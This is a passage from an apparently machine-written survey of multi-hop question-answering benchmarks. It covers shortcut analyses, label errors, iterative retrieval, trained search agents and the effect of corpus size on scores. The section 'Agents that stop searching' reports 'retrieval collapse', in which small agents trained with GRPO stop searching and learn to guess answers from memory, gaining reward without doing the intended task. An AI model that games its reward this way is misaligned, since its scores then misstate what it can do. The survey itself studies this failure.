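| DiRe score | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| Model that sees only the question | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
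| Model that sees only the paragraphs | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |

People did slightly worse on MuSiQue than on the other two benchmarks, while the shortcut models lost about half their points or more. Wording or label problems that affect people and models alike are therefore unlikely to explain most of the models' drop. In the last row, a model that never saw the question got half the points on 2WikiMultihopQA, probably because the composition rules make it easy to guess which fact a question will ask for.

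DiRe scores estimate how well a model can do without connecting facts. The model tested first selects paragraphs and then answers from them. Its ordinary F1 was 47.3 on MuSiQue and 79.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA, but its DiRe score was about 80% of its ordinary score on both, so MuSiQue looks less impressive by this comparison. MuSiQue greatly reduced what the model could score through shortcuts, but the model gained little by connecting facts instead. Its low score shows both that MuSiQue is hard to answer through shortcuts and that the model was poor at multi-hop reasoning.

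Another model follows the intended route more closely by splitting the question into steps, answering each one and inserting the answer in the next. It had the highest score of the models tested on the development set, 49.8, but its F1 fell from 57.9 on two-step questions to 47.9 on three-step and 28.1 on four-step ones. The end-to-end model, a Longformer that reads all the paragraphs at once, scored around 42 at every length. The step-by-step model's decline is roughly what p^k predicts. Treating 57.9 as a success rate gives p ≈ 0.76, and so about 44 at three steps and 34 at four. The end-to-end model's flat scores are what one would expect from a model that mostly guesses from the last step, although questions of different lengths may also differ in other ways.

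### What the filter and the train-test split contribute

Trivedi and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark without some of its safeguards and retrained the models each time.

| Version | One-paragraph model | Only the paragraphs | End-to-end model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 32.0 | 3.4 | 42.3 |
| Without the disconnection filter | 59.2 | 8.6 | 60.6 |
| With a random train-test split | 85.1 | 69.5 | 87.3 |

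Without the filter, reading all the paragraphs together raised scores by only about 1 point over reading one, compared with 10 points on the finished benchmark. The comparison is imperfect because a language model, rather than people, wrote the questions for the unfiltered version.

The random split had an even larger effect. One single-hop question can appear in up to 100 multi-hop questions, so a random split puts many of the same steps in both the training and the test data. Models could then learn the answers, and one model reached 69.5 without being given the question. A careful split prevents models from reusing facts learned from MuSiQue's training set, but not facts that a language model already learned from Wikipedia.

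### Better distractors matter as much as more of them

The distractor experiment is the one most directly relevant to whether a few-document test needs a large corpus. Trivedi and colleagues varied the number of paragraphs and the source of the distractors. They searched for distractors either in all of Wikipedia or, as in the finished benchmark, only among paragraphs that are gold for some single-hop question.

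| Paragraphs supplied | Source of distractors | One-paragraph model | End-to-end model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All of Wikipedia | 42.5 | 57.2 |
| 10 | Other questions' gold paragraphs | 28.0 | 54.1 |
| 20 | All of Wikipedia | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| 20 | Other questions' gold paragraphs | 32.0 | 42.3 |

With 20 paragraphs, changing the source of the distractors lowered the end-to-end model's F1 by 8 points, from 50.3 to 42.3. With Wikipedia distractors, doubling the number of paragraphs lowered it by 7 points. The one-paragraph model's F1 fell by less than a point when the number of paragraphs doubled with Wikipedia distractors, but by 10 to 15 points when the source changed.

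The larger collection probably gave weaker distractors because MuSiQue's gold paragraphs come from datasets whose builders had already picked them as good material for a question, so they look different from most of Wikipedia. A model can learn this difference and ignore many distractors without reading the question. With 20 paragraphs, the model that saw only the paragraphs identified the gold ones with an F1 of 66.4 when the distractors came from Wikipedia, but an F1 of 0 when they were other questions' gold paragraphs. HotpotQA's distractors seem to have a similar weakness, since BERT lost 22 points when Min and colleagues replaced them with different ones.

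Trivedi and colleagues conclude that 20 paragraphs make the benchmark harder and less open to cheating than 10. Their figures support the claim about difficulty better than the claim about cheating. With distractors taken from other questions' gold paragraphs, the one-paragraph model scored slightly higher with 20 paragraphs (32.0) than with 10 (28.0).

These results also qualify the advice to force multi-hop reasoning by using a very large collection. A larger collection helps only if it adds paragraphs that compete with the right answer. Twenty well-chosen paragraphs can do this better than the 500 search results in Min and colleagues' experiment, where a one-paragraph reader still scored 53, though the comparison is rough because the two benchmarks have different questions.

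### Unanswerable twins

MuSiQue-Full, a version of the benchmark, pairs each question with a copy that has the same wording but insufficient evidence. To make each copy, Trivedi and colleagues picked one step at random and made sure its answer did not appear in any of the 20 paragraphs. This is safer than removing a labeled gold paragraph from HotpotQA, where a distractor may state the same fact. One of the team judged 50 examples by hand and agreed with the label on 45.

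Scoring follows the sufficiency transformation of HotpotQA but uses pairs instead of groups of three, so a system that misjudges the evidence in either version gets zero for the pair. The scores below are from the test set.

| Model | Answerable questions only | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Selects paragraphs, then answers | 52.3 | 34.8 |
| End-to-end | 40.7 | 24.0 |
| One-paragraph | 35.7 | 2.3 |
| Only the question | 4.6 | 0.0 |

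The one-paragraph model falls from 35.7 to 2.3 partly because the paragraph with the final answer appears in both versions when the missing fact belongs to an earlier step. A model that reads only this paragraph will give the same verdict on both versions, so it must get one wrong. The near-zero score therefore confirms that the pairs block this shortcut, but it doesn't measure how often other models use it. The models that read several paragraphs lost 14 to 17 points, partly because they also had to judge correctly whether each version was answerable.

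### Unnatural questions and faulty labels

Composition can produce questions that nobody would ask. One of Trivedi and colleagues' examples asks how many Germans there are in the colony on Aruba's continent that Prazeres's country once ruled. The reader has to work out that Aruba is in South America, that Prazeres is in Portugal and that the colony was Brazil. These facts have nothing in common except the entities that link them. High scores on such questions may be weak evidence of how well a system answers the questions people actually ask, where the steps usually serve some purpose. The odd wording can also make a question harder without adding steps.

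Chu and colleagues found that many benchmark questions have more serious faults. They drew 600 few-document questions from MuSiQue, 400 from HotpotQA and 300 from 2WikiMultihopQA, aiming for groups of similar size after checking. Two people checked whether the evidence supported the reference answer and no other, and only 866 of the 1,300 questions passed. If the groups came out equal, about half of the MuSiQue questions failed, compared with 28% for HotpotQA and 4% for 2WikiMultihopQA. This estimate rests only on the sample sizes, but it suggests that MuSiQue's labels are much less reliable than those of the other two.

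Faulty labels limit how well any system can score. Crowd workers scored 78.0 on MuSiQue, or 88.6 when only the best of the three workers' answers counts, so people who read the same paragraphs often gave different answers. A MuSiQue score of 60 may be closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

The disconnection filter can add to this problem. It retains closing questions that Longformer failed to answer with the entity masked, and a model can fail either because the question needs the entity or because the question is badly written. An earlier step dropped questions that no model could answer, but this removed only the worst of the badly written ones.

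2WikiMultihopQA has a different weakness. *SupportChain* (2026) reports that when a search system answered questions that chain two relations, most of the answers marked wrong were right in content but worded differently from the single reference answer, such as "Filipino" for "Philippines".

### Scores of current language models

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reasoning Diverges*, gave ten open-weight models the supplied paragraphs and asked them to reason step by step. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged the answers. The table shows the percentage correct for five of the ten models.

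| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.2 | 66.4 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.6 | 81.6 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.0 | 79.6 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.8 | 80.8 | 60.8 |
| Gemma3-12B | 79.0 | 78.2 | 54.0 |

Each model scored 11 to 25 points lower on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA. From Qwen2.5-32B to Qwen3-32B, accuracy rose by 9 points on HotpotQA and hardly at all on MuSiQue. The newer model may be better at things that help only on HotpotQA, such as remembering facts or taking shortcuts. But the same pattern would appear if faulty labels kept both models from scoring much above 60 on MuSiQue.

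Chu and colleagues' results on screened questions give some support to the explanation based on labels. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and a model from the Ministral family answered 81.4% of these questions correctly across the three benchmarks. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the two Qwen3 models averaged 71% and 74% on unscreened questions from the same benchmarks. The prompts and judges differed, so only part of the gap may come from removing bad questions.

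Exact-match scores are lower and vary a lot with the set-up. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, tested 1,246 two-step MuSiQue questions. Llama-3.1-8B got 40.5% right with only the two gold paragraphs, and 23.3% on average with 16 distractors added. Qwen3-8B did about as well with distractors as without them when it reasoned before answering. Paragraph order alone changed Ministral-8B's score by 11 points, from 29.7% when both gold paragraphs were among the first six of the 18 to 18.7% when they were among the middle six.

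Some experiments do not supply all the evidence. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) cuts MuSiQue's contexts at 12,000 characters, which removes at least one gold paragraph for 8.6% of the questions.

Two more studies report exact match by number of steps on the whole development set. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3.5 models briefly on single-hop questions, then tested them on the full questions with all 20 paragraphs. They also tried giving the models MuSiQue's own list of steps to answer one at a time. In *Track, Rank, Crack* (Liu, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an agent that could search only the 20 paragraphs supplied with each question.

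| Model and set-up | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, full question | 43.1 | 39.2 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, steps supplied | 63.4 | 55.7 | 43.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard agent | 54.6 | 52.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, agent that keeps structured notes | 66.5 | 63.7 | 53.1 |

When given the steps, the small model scored 20 points higher on two-step questions using the same paragraphs. Much of its difficulty with these questions was working out which facts to look for and in what order. Its training on single-hop questions may have made this worse by teaching it to treat every question as one step. The gain was only about 6 points on four-step questions, where an early mistake can make every later step wrong.

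Liu's agents show that how a model organises its work can matter as much as how well it reads. Structured notes listing confirmed facts, possible answers and open questions, together with a prompt to answer before turns run out, raised MuSiQue scores by about 11 to 12 points. The standard agent failed on 17.8% of four-step questions by using all 20 turns without answering, rather than by giving a wrong answer. With notes, the agent scored about as well on two-step MuSiQue questions (66.5) as on HotpotQA (66.1).

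None of these models was among the strongest at the end of 2026. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, three newer models averaged 94.9% on 73 original MuSiQue questions with all the evidence supplied. Those questions may be cleaner than the rest, but the result suggests that the best models have little room left to improve on MuSiQue questions with correct labels.

### Do shortcuts work again for newer models?

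Trivedi and colleagues' filter removed the shortcuts that a 2021 Longformer could find. They worried that this might make the benchmark hard only for similar models, so they also tested an older kind of neural network, the design used for HotpotQA's 2018 baseline. It scored 13.6, far below Longformer's 42.3. That rules out their worry, but it doesn't show whether the benchmark is hard for the stronger models that came later.

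Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, used the unanswerable twins to test more recent open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters. When a model had answered a question correctly with the full evidence, it gave the same answer to the unanswerable version 18% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

The models probably kept a larger share of their correct answers where a shortcut is possible. When the missing step is the last one, the final answer is nowhere in the paragraphs, so the model cannot copy it. If each step is equally likely to be the missing one, this happens in about 40% of the twins. If all the repeated answers came from the other 60%, the models kept about a third of their correct answers there. They could also have recalled some of these answers from memory.

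Memory probably also helped the stronger models that Tao and colleagues tested, which kept most of their correct answers on original MuSiQue questions when a piece of evidence was removed. MuSiQue's condition includes a test for memory, but that test used Longformer, which had much less stored knowledge than current models.

The intermediate steps also suggest that models can answer correctly without following the intended chain. Shin and colleagues had the 9-billion-parameter model write answers to MuSiQue training questions by following the supplied steps. On four-step questions, 70.5% of its final answers were correct, but about half of these (36.8% of all answers) came with at least one step that differed from the reference. Some of the differences are only in wording, since the check accepted a single version of each step's answer. Others are probably real errors that did not affect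 the result, either because the last step had only one plausible answer or because the model remembered it. On two-step questions, only 8.9% of all answers were correct despite a differing step, so longer chains may give a model more chances to be right without following them.

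## HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue as search tasks over small and large corpora

Many recent papers that report scores on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue require the system to search for the relevant paragraphs instead of supplying them. The benchmarks provide little guidance on which corpus to search. MuSiQue's leaderboard covers only the few-document setting, and HotpotQA's search leaderboard uses only introductory paragraphs, so researchers choose their own corpora, which range from about 6,000 passages to 36 million. A score therefore depends on whether the system can find a document that the question doesn't mention, and on how many other documents it has to search through.

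### Why one search misses the second document

One MuSiQue question asks which county Erik Hort's birthplace is part of. The article on Hort gives the birthplace as Montebello, New York, which the question doesn't name, and the article on Montebello leads to the county. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu et al., 2025) reports the results of running this question through NV-Embed-v2, a strong retrieval model. The first three were the articles on Erik Hort, on Horton Park in Minnesota and on Hertfordshire. The park probably ranked high because its name resembles Hort's, and Hertfordshire because it is a county.

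NV-Embed-v2 turns every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, before any question arrives. It then turns the question into a vector and returns the passages whose vectors are closest. This method, dense retrieval, helps when a question and a document use different words for the same thing, but much less when the document is about something the question never mentions.

Comparison questions can have the same problem, even though they name both things to compare. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (Ming, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of a question asking which film has the older director, *The Gamecock* or *Monster A Go-Go*. One search may find both film pages but miss the directors' biographies, which contain their birth dates, because the question names neither director.

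Searches over all of Wikipedia often fail to retrieve a passage containing the answer. In *Chain-of-Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched about 36 million passages with E5-large, a dense retriever. The answer appeared in the top ten passages for 59.1% of HotpotQA questions, 54.9% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 29.0% of MuSiQue questions. Extending the list to 100 passages raised the MuSiQue figure only to 52.7%.

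### Searching in steps

The usual remedy is to search more than once and let each search use what the last one found. For the Hort question, a stepwise system would work roughly like this:

1. Search with the original question and find the article on Erik Hort.
2. Read it and note the birthplace, Montebello.
3. Write a new query, such as "Which county is Montebello, New York, in?"
4. Search again, find the article on Montebello and answer.

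Researchers had tried versions of this by 2019. GoldEn Retriever wrote its second query from the results of its first, and Min and colleagues' DecompRC searched Wikipedia with a simpler sub-question instead of the full question. Multi-hop dense retrieval, which Wenhan Xiong and colleagues published in 2021, encoded the question together with the first passage it had found and searched again with the new vector, so it never had to write a second query in words. In IRCoT, published in 2023 by the team that built MuSiQue, a language model writes one sentence of reasoning, searches with that sentence, reads the results and writes the next sentence.

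IRCoT only prompts a model to do this. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained one, Llama 3.1 8B, and called the system CoRAG, for chain-of-retrieval. Question-answering datasets usually contain only questions and final answers, so they first had a model generate the missing steps. It writes each sub-question from the original question Q and everything found so far:

Q_i = LLM(Q, Q_1 … Q_(i−1), A_1 … A_(i−1))

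It then searches with Q_i and writes a sub-answer A_i from the results. The chain ends when a sub-answer matches the correct final answer A or the chain reaches its maximum length L. For each question, Wang, Chen and colleagues kept the sampled chain that made the correct answer most probable, measured by log P(A | Q, Q_1 … Q_L, A_1 … A_L), and trained the model on the chains they kept. A chain that found the right passage by luck could also be kept, so the training data may include some bad searches.

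The table gives answer F1 for Llama 3.1 8B in several set-ups. "Three examples" means the prompt contained three solved questions and the model had no special training.

| Set-up | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search, three examples | 28.8 | 32.1 | 9.7 |
| One search, three examples | 46.6 | 39.9 | 15.4 |
| One search, trained on multi-hop questions | 63.5 | 60.7 | 28.1 |
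| CoRAG, six steps | 67.5 | 75.5 | 38.5 |
| CoRAG, ten steps, best of eight chains | 69.8 | 77.3 | 42.4 |

Six-step search beat the trained one-search model by 4 points on HotpotQA, 15 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 10 on MuSiQue. The small gain on HotpotQA fits Samadi and Rafiei's finding that most of its questions contain some clue to both gold paragraphs, which gives a single search a fair chance of retrieving both.

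On HotpotQA, training on multi-hop questions mattered more than searching in steps. This training raised the one-search F1 by 17 points, probably in part because the model learned the expected short answer style. A trained system and one given only a few examples are therefore hard to compare, even on the same corpus.

Stepwise search also found the answer more often. The answer appeared in CoRAG's top ten passages for 72.1% of HotpotQA questions, 81.4% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 47.1% of MuSiQue questions. On 2WikiMultihopQA, even the top 100 passages of a single search contained the answer for only 74.6% of questions. A question counts if the answer string appears anywhere in the passages, so this measure differs from recall of gold paragraphs.

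How a system searches can matter more than which retriever it uses. Wang, Chen and colleagues replaced CoRAG's E5-large retriever with BM25, an older word-matching method, without retraining. With BM25 and up to six steps, CoRAG had exact-match scores of 51.6 on HotpotQA, 62.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 23.5 on MuSiQue. A trained model that searched only once, but with the better E5-large retriever, scored 50.3, 55.1 and 17.4.

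### Agents that learn when to search

CoRAG normally runs a fixed number of steps, while a search agent decides after each result whether to search again or answer. *GrepSeek* (2026), by Salemi, Zeng and colleagues, compares several agents with simpler methods on the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, and the same 21 million Wikipedia passages. Every method that searches, except GrepSeek, uses the same dense retriever. The scores below are answer F1.

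| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 28.4 | 33.5 | 11.5 |
| One search | 45.5 | 35.0 | 16.1 |
| IRCoT | 34.6 | 16.4 | 12.1 |
| Search-o1, an agent without search training | 48.3 | 40.1 | 25.2 |
| Search-R1, a trained agent | 55.9 | 43.0 | 28.8 |
| GrepSeek, a trained agent | 62.3 | 51.8 | 30.1 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, a single search added only 1.5 points to the score without search. IRCoT, which searches in steps, did worse than a single search on all three benchmarks, and on 2WikiMultihopQA it scored half what the model scored without documents. This may be because IRCoT searches with whatever sentence the model has just written, so an early mistake becomes the next query. The IRCoT scores come from a rerun on a 2026 model, and the method may have worked better with the models and prompts it was designed for.

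The trained agents did best, and training also improved their scores on benchmarks they had not trained on. Search-R1 and GrepSeek trained on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of mostly single-step questions from Google searches, but not on 2WikiMultihopQA or MuSiQue. GrepSeek's lead over Search-R1 is statistically significant on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA but not on MuSiQue.

GrepSeek has no retriever. The agent writes shell commands that look for exact strings in the text of Wikipedia, and it usually chains several filters in one command. Its training examples start from the end of the chain:

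1. A "tutor" model that knows the answer writes a command to find a document supporting it. The command may not contain the answer itself.
2. The tutor picks out the entity that links this document to the previous step, and then looks for a document that supports that entity.
3. When the chain reaches the question, Salemi and colleagues reverse it.
4. A "planner" model that doesn't know the answer writes the reasoning for each step, and the tutor corrects it so that it leads to the verified command.

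Without the ban on searching for the answer, the tutor could find the county article for the Hort question by typing the county's name, which a real searcher would not know. The agent learned from 10,000 such examples and then through reinforcement learning, with its answer F1 as the reward. After training, it ran 2.8 to 3.8 commands per question on multi-hop benchmarks and 2.3 to 2.7 on single-step ones. Because it relies on exact matching, the agent can miss a name spelled with different accents. Its results also come in file order, so a good passage may come after weaker ones.

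### Agents that stop searching

A search agent's score can also rise without any searching. Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Can David Beat Goliath?*, describe a failure they call retrieval collapse, in which a small model learns to answer from memory. It results from GRPO, a common training method in which the model attempts each question several times and the training favours the attempts that beat the group's average. If R_i is the reward for attempt i, the training signal is

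A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

On a multi-hop question, the agent usually gets a reward only if it finds the bridge document and then the answer document. With few attempts, it may never find both. In that case it gets rewards only for lucky guesses, and it learns to guess.

The table shows exact-match scores for agents built on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The large training budget allows up to 3,072 attempts per update and the small one up to 144.

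| Agent | Searches per question | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no search | 0 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| GRPO, large budget | 0.00 | 14.6 | 24.4 | 2.2 |
| Tree-GRPO, large budget | 1.00 | 29.5 | 26.8 | 6.6 |
| Tree-GRPO, small budget | 0.00 | 12.9 | 20.5 | 2.1 |
| DAVID-GRPO, small budget | 3.13 | 23.5 | 26.7 | 8.0 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, the GRPO agent that never searched scored 24.4, and DAVID-GRPO, which searched about three times per question, scored 26.7. The untrained model scored 4.3, so most of the gain did not require search. The agent may have learned the expected answer format and how to guess between the two things that a comparison question names. A score of about 25 on this benchmark is weak evidence that a small agent can search. MuSiQue is a better test of search, because agents that never searched scored about 2 on it.

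Han and colleagues avoid the collapse by putting four successful example searches into the early training groups and by rewarding the agent for finding evidence as well as for answering. The evidence reward, which counts for half of the total, is the share of the needed documents that the agent has found at any point. When no attempt in a group earns the full reward, they keep the most promising attempt up to its last useful search and let the model continue from there. The collapse seems to affect mainly very small models. Tree-GRPO agents with 7 billion parameters averaged 1.9 searches per question on the small budget.

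### Full-Wikipedia scores of stronger models

Later in 2026, *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (Kim, Kim and colleagues) tested eight search agents, all running on GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. Each agent answered the same 500 questions per benchmark by searching about 20 million Wikipedia passages, and a language model judged the answers. Two of the agents use an ordinary search engine, and some run shell commands. The paper's own agent, IndexAct, builds and combines sets of candidate documents, and sees only the size of each set until it asks to read something.

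IndexAct had the highest accuracy on all three benchmarks, with 71.8% on HotpotQA, 69.2% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 46.2% on MuSiQue, but an ordinary agent with a dense retriever was close behind at 69.2%, 69.0% and 44.4%. HotpotQA no longer separates search methods well at this level, since all eight agents scored between 68.2% and 71.8%, and a score based on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points. The same agents ranged from 30.5% to 73.5% on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of much harder research questions.

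The highest full-Wikipedia scores come from *Beyond Semantic Similarity*. Its agents search the raw text with shell commands, as GrepSeek does, but have no special training. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent correctly answered 88% of HotpotQA questions, 82% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 74% of MuSiQue questions while searching 21,015,324 passages. The test used only 50 questions per benchmark, so the true MuSiQue accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 84%.

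Kim and colleagues' experiment lets us check these small samples because it includes the weaker of the two agents, which uses GPT-5.4 nano. This agent scored 72%, 68% and 40% on the 50-question samples and 68.6%, 63.6% and 42.0% on 500 questions, so its small-sample scores were off by less than 5 points.

Replacing GPT-5.4 nano with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and giving the model stronger tools raised MuSiQue accuracy from 40% to 74% on the same corpus. A low score on full Wikipedia can therefore reflect a weak search agent as much as a hard corpus. But agents like the stronger one can take an hour or more per question, according to Salemi and colleagues.

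### The same benchmark names, different corpora

Many papers on these three benchmarks search only a pooled corpus. HippoRAG, a 2024 retrieval system, established the practice of building this corpus from the paragraphs supplied with 1,000 questions per benchmark. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues used the same method to test HippoRAG's successor, HippoRAG 2, with pools of 9,811 passages for HotpotQA, 6,119 for 2WikiMultihopQA and 11,656 for MuSiQue. Each pool is smaller than the total number of paragraphs supplied with its questions because many questions share paragraphs.

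Ming and colleagues use the first 500 questions of each benchmark with the context supplied in the dataset, and they state that this is not open-domain retrieval over all of Wikipedia. *CMT-RAG* (2026) builds a larger corpus by pooling all the paragraphs that the benchmarks released, which gives 507,494 documents for HotpotQA and 398,354 for 2WikiMultihopQA. It notes that this also differs from the official full-wiki setting. *Covering the Unseen* (2026) uses both a corpus of a million passages that is guaranteed to contain the gold ones and the whole of Wikipedia.

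The table lists these papers' figures in the order HotpotQA / 2WikiMultihopQA / MuSiQue, with a dash for each missing figure.

| Paper, system and model | Questions per benchmark | Passages searched | Recall (%) | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming and colleagues: LLM-Wiki, GLM-5.1 | 500 | At most 5,000 / 5,000 / 10,000 | – | F1 83.9 / 91.1 / 73.9 |
| Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues: HippoRAG 2, Llama 3.3 70B | 1,000 | 9,811 / 6,119 / 11,656 | 96.3 / 90.4 / 74.7 (gold passages in top 5) | F1 75.5 / 71.0 / 48.6 |
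| *Covering the Unseen*: GeoRAG, small corpus | – | 1 million | 91.7 / 90.3 / – (top 200) | – |
| *Covering the Unseen*: GeoRAG, full Wikipedia | – | About 21 million | 71.4 / 68.2 / – (top 200) | Exact match 35.6 / 30.5 / – |
| Kim and colleagues: IndexAct, GPT-5.4 nano | 500 | About 20 million | – | Judged 71.8 / 69.2 / 46.2 |
| Salemi and colleagues: GrepSeek, Qwen3.5-9B | – | 21 million | – | F1 62.3 / 51.8 / 30.1 |
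| *Beyond Semantic Similarity*: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 21,015,324 | – | Judged 88 / 82 / 74 |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues: CoRAG, Llama 3.1 8B | – | About 36 million | 72.1 / 81.4 / 47.1 (answer string in top 10) | F1 69.8 / 77.3 / 42.4 |

This table doesn't isolate the effect of corpus size, because the models, questions and scoring also change from row to row. For example, when Ming and colleagues ran HippoRAG 2 with a newer model and their own 500 questions, its F1 was 80.5 on HotpotQA, 83.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 62.4 on MuSiQue. These scores are 5 to 14 points higher than in the original paper, though both tests used pooled corpora.

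Comparing scores across papers can even make searching a full corpus look easier than answering from supplied paragraphs. Liu's standard Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent got between 42% and 55% exact match on MuSiQue with only the 20 supplied paragraphs per question. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, the same model got 74% with 21 million passages to search. This is not evidence that the larger corpus helped, because the 74% comes from a language-model judge, a different agent and 50 questions. Barati and colleagues, whose best system has an F1 of 89.0 on HotpotQA with the paragraphs supplied, also warn that such results are not interchangeable with those from corpus search.

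### Why a pool makes search easier

A pooled corpus is certain to contain every gold paragraph in the exact form the benchmark uses, so a good enough retriever could bring R in the accounting identity up to 1. A separate copy of Wikipedia may not contain every paragraph in that form. HotpotQA's paragraphs come from the Wikipedia of October 2017, while many of the systems above search a 2018 copy cut into pieces of about 100 words. A fact may have moved between the two versions, or the cut may have separated it from the name it belongs to.

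A small pool also contains far fewer competing passages. If a useful word in the question occurs in one passage per thousand, it would occur in about 10 passages in HippoRAG 2's HotpotQA pool and about 21,000 in a corpus of 21 million. Retrieving the right passage in the top five results is therefore much easier in the pool. This comparison is rough because a pool is not a random sample of Wikipedia.

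HotpotQA's distractors resemble their question, so the first search over a pool is harder than the pool's size suggests. But the dataset has no distractors chosen to resemble the second query. Once a system knows that Hort was born in Montebello, it has to find the right Montebello. Wikipedia has articles on several places with that name, including one in California and one in Quebec, while a pool assembled from passages for other questions may well contain only one. Pooling therefore probably helps most with finding the second document, which is the hard part of a bridge question.

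One advantage of a small pool as a test of multi-hop reasoning is that it is less likely than the whole of Wikipedia to include a page outside the gold set that answers the question by itself. Recall of the gold paragraphs is therefore a better guide to whether the system found the evidence.

### One system on a small and a large corpus

Isolating the effect of corpus size requires keeping the rest of the system the same, and *Covering the Unseen* comes closest to doing this for these benchmarks. Its main experiments search the million-passage corpus, which is guaranteed to contain the gold passages. A further test runs the full pipeline on about 21 million Wikipedia passages without adding the gold ones. In that test, recall among the top 200 results fell from 91.7% to 71.4% on HotpotQA and from 90.3% to 68.2% on 2WikiMultihopQA, and exact match also fell.

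A loss of 20 to 22 points of recall is large, especially with 200 results allowed. The loss from a typical pool to full Wikipedia might be larger still, because the million-passage corpus is already about a hundred times the size of HippoRAG 2's pools. But the test changes both the number of competing passages and the guarantee that the gold passages are there, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

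GeoRAG chooses five passages that together cover what the question asks for, while the baseline takes the five most similar ones. On full Wikipedia, GeoRAG's exact match was 35.6 against the baseline's 27.9 on HotpotQA, and 30.5 against 23.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA. These leads of 7.7 and 6.9 points are most of the lead it had on the smaller corpus, though the scores themselves held up less well.

*Retrieval from Within* (2026) tests INTRA, a method that retrieves passages using a language model's attention. INTRA found the complete evidence more often than the methods it was compared with in a pool of 100 million tokens, and it kept its lead on the multi-hop benchmarks when the corpus grew 30-fold to the full Wikipedia. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) also tests one system at both scales, running LogicalRAG on pools of about 6,000 to 11,000 passages and on a Wikipedia-scale corpus.

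Tests on other benchmarks vary the size of the corpus more gradually. *AtlasNav* (2026) uses PhantomWiki, in which chains of relations connect short articles about entities. Its shell-command agent answered 70.0% of 200 questions correctly with 100,000 files and 58.5% with about a million, but its accuracy did not fall at the two sizes in between. On BrowseComp-Plus, the Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent from *Beyond Semantic Similarity* scored 13.6 points lower when the corpus doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 documents, and it made more than twice as many tool calls. IndexAct, which looks words up in an index instead of scanning the text, scored between 70% and 74% on 100 questions as the corpus grew from 100,000 to 800,000 documents. How much accuracy falls with a larger corpus therefore depends on how the agent searches, and no fixed correction could convert scores on pooled corpora into scores on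 full Wikipedia.

### What pooled corpora are good for

Small pools make it practical to test methods that process every passage in advance. HippoRAG 2 has a language model extract facts from each passage, such as "Erik Hort, born in, Montebello", and joins them into a graph, so a search that starts at Hort can follow the link to Montebello without a second query. Ming and colleagues' LLM-Wiki has a model rewrite the passages as linked pages, which an agent then browses. Processing 21 million passages with either method would take over 2,000 times as much computation as processing the 9,811 in the HotpotQA pool. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* left graph-based systems out of its large-scale test because their released software needs a graph of the entire corpus.

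A pool is also easy to reproduce, because the paragraphs come with the benchmark and two teams that use the same questions can search exactly the same text. If they also use the same reader, differences in the score come from retrieval. In Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues' test, all the methods used Llama 3.3 70B to write the answers. On 2WikiMultihopQA, HippoRAG 2 found 90.4% of the gold passages in its top five results and reached an answer F1 of 71.0, while NV-Embed-v2 found 76.5% and reached 61.5. On HotpotQA, NV-Embed-v2 already found 94.5%, so the small pool left almost no room to improve retrieval, and HippoRAG 2 raised F1 by only 0.2 points.

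LLM-Wiki beat an ordinary dense search by 13 F1 points on MuSiQue, but its agent could make up to 15 tool calls, while the dense search ran once and returned five passages. Part of the gain may come from searching repeatedly, which CoRAG does without linked pages. Ming and colleagues acknowledge that they compare whole systems without equalising every part. In their ablations, both the linked pages and the step-by-step reading contributed to the gain.

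The best retriever on a pool may not be the best on full Wikipedia. In Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues' HotpotQA pool, replacing BM25 with NV-Embed-v2 raised F1 from 63.4 to 75.3. In Salemi and colleagues' one-search test on 21 million passages, replacing BM25 with a different dense retriever raised it only from 44.3 to 45.5. The two tests also used different answering models, so corpus size may not explain the smaller gain. But while GeoRAG and INTRA kept their leads on a larger corpus, dense retrieval's lead over BM25 may not have carried over, so a retriever's lead on a pool needs checking on the larger corpus before anyone relies on it there.

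## BrowseComp-Plus: the same questions with search and with all evidence supplied

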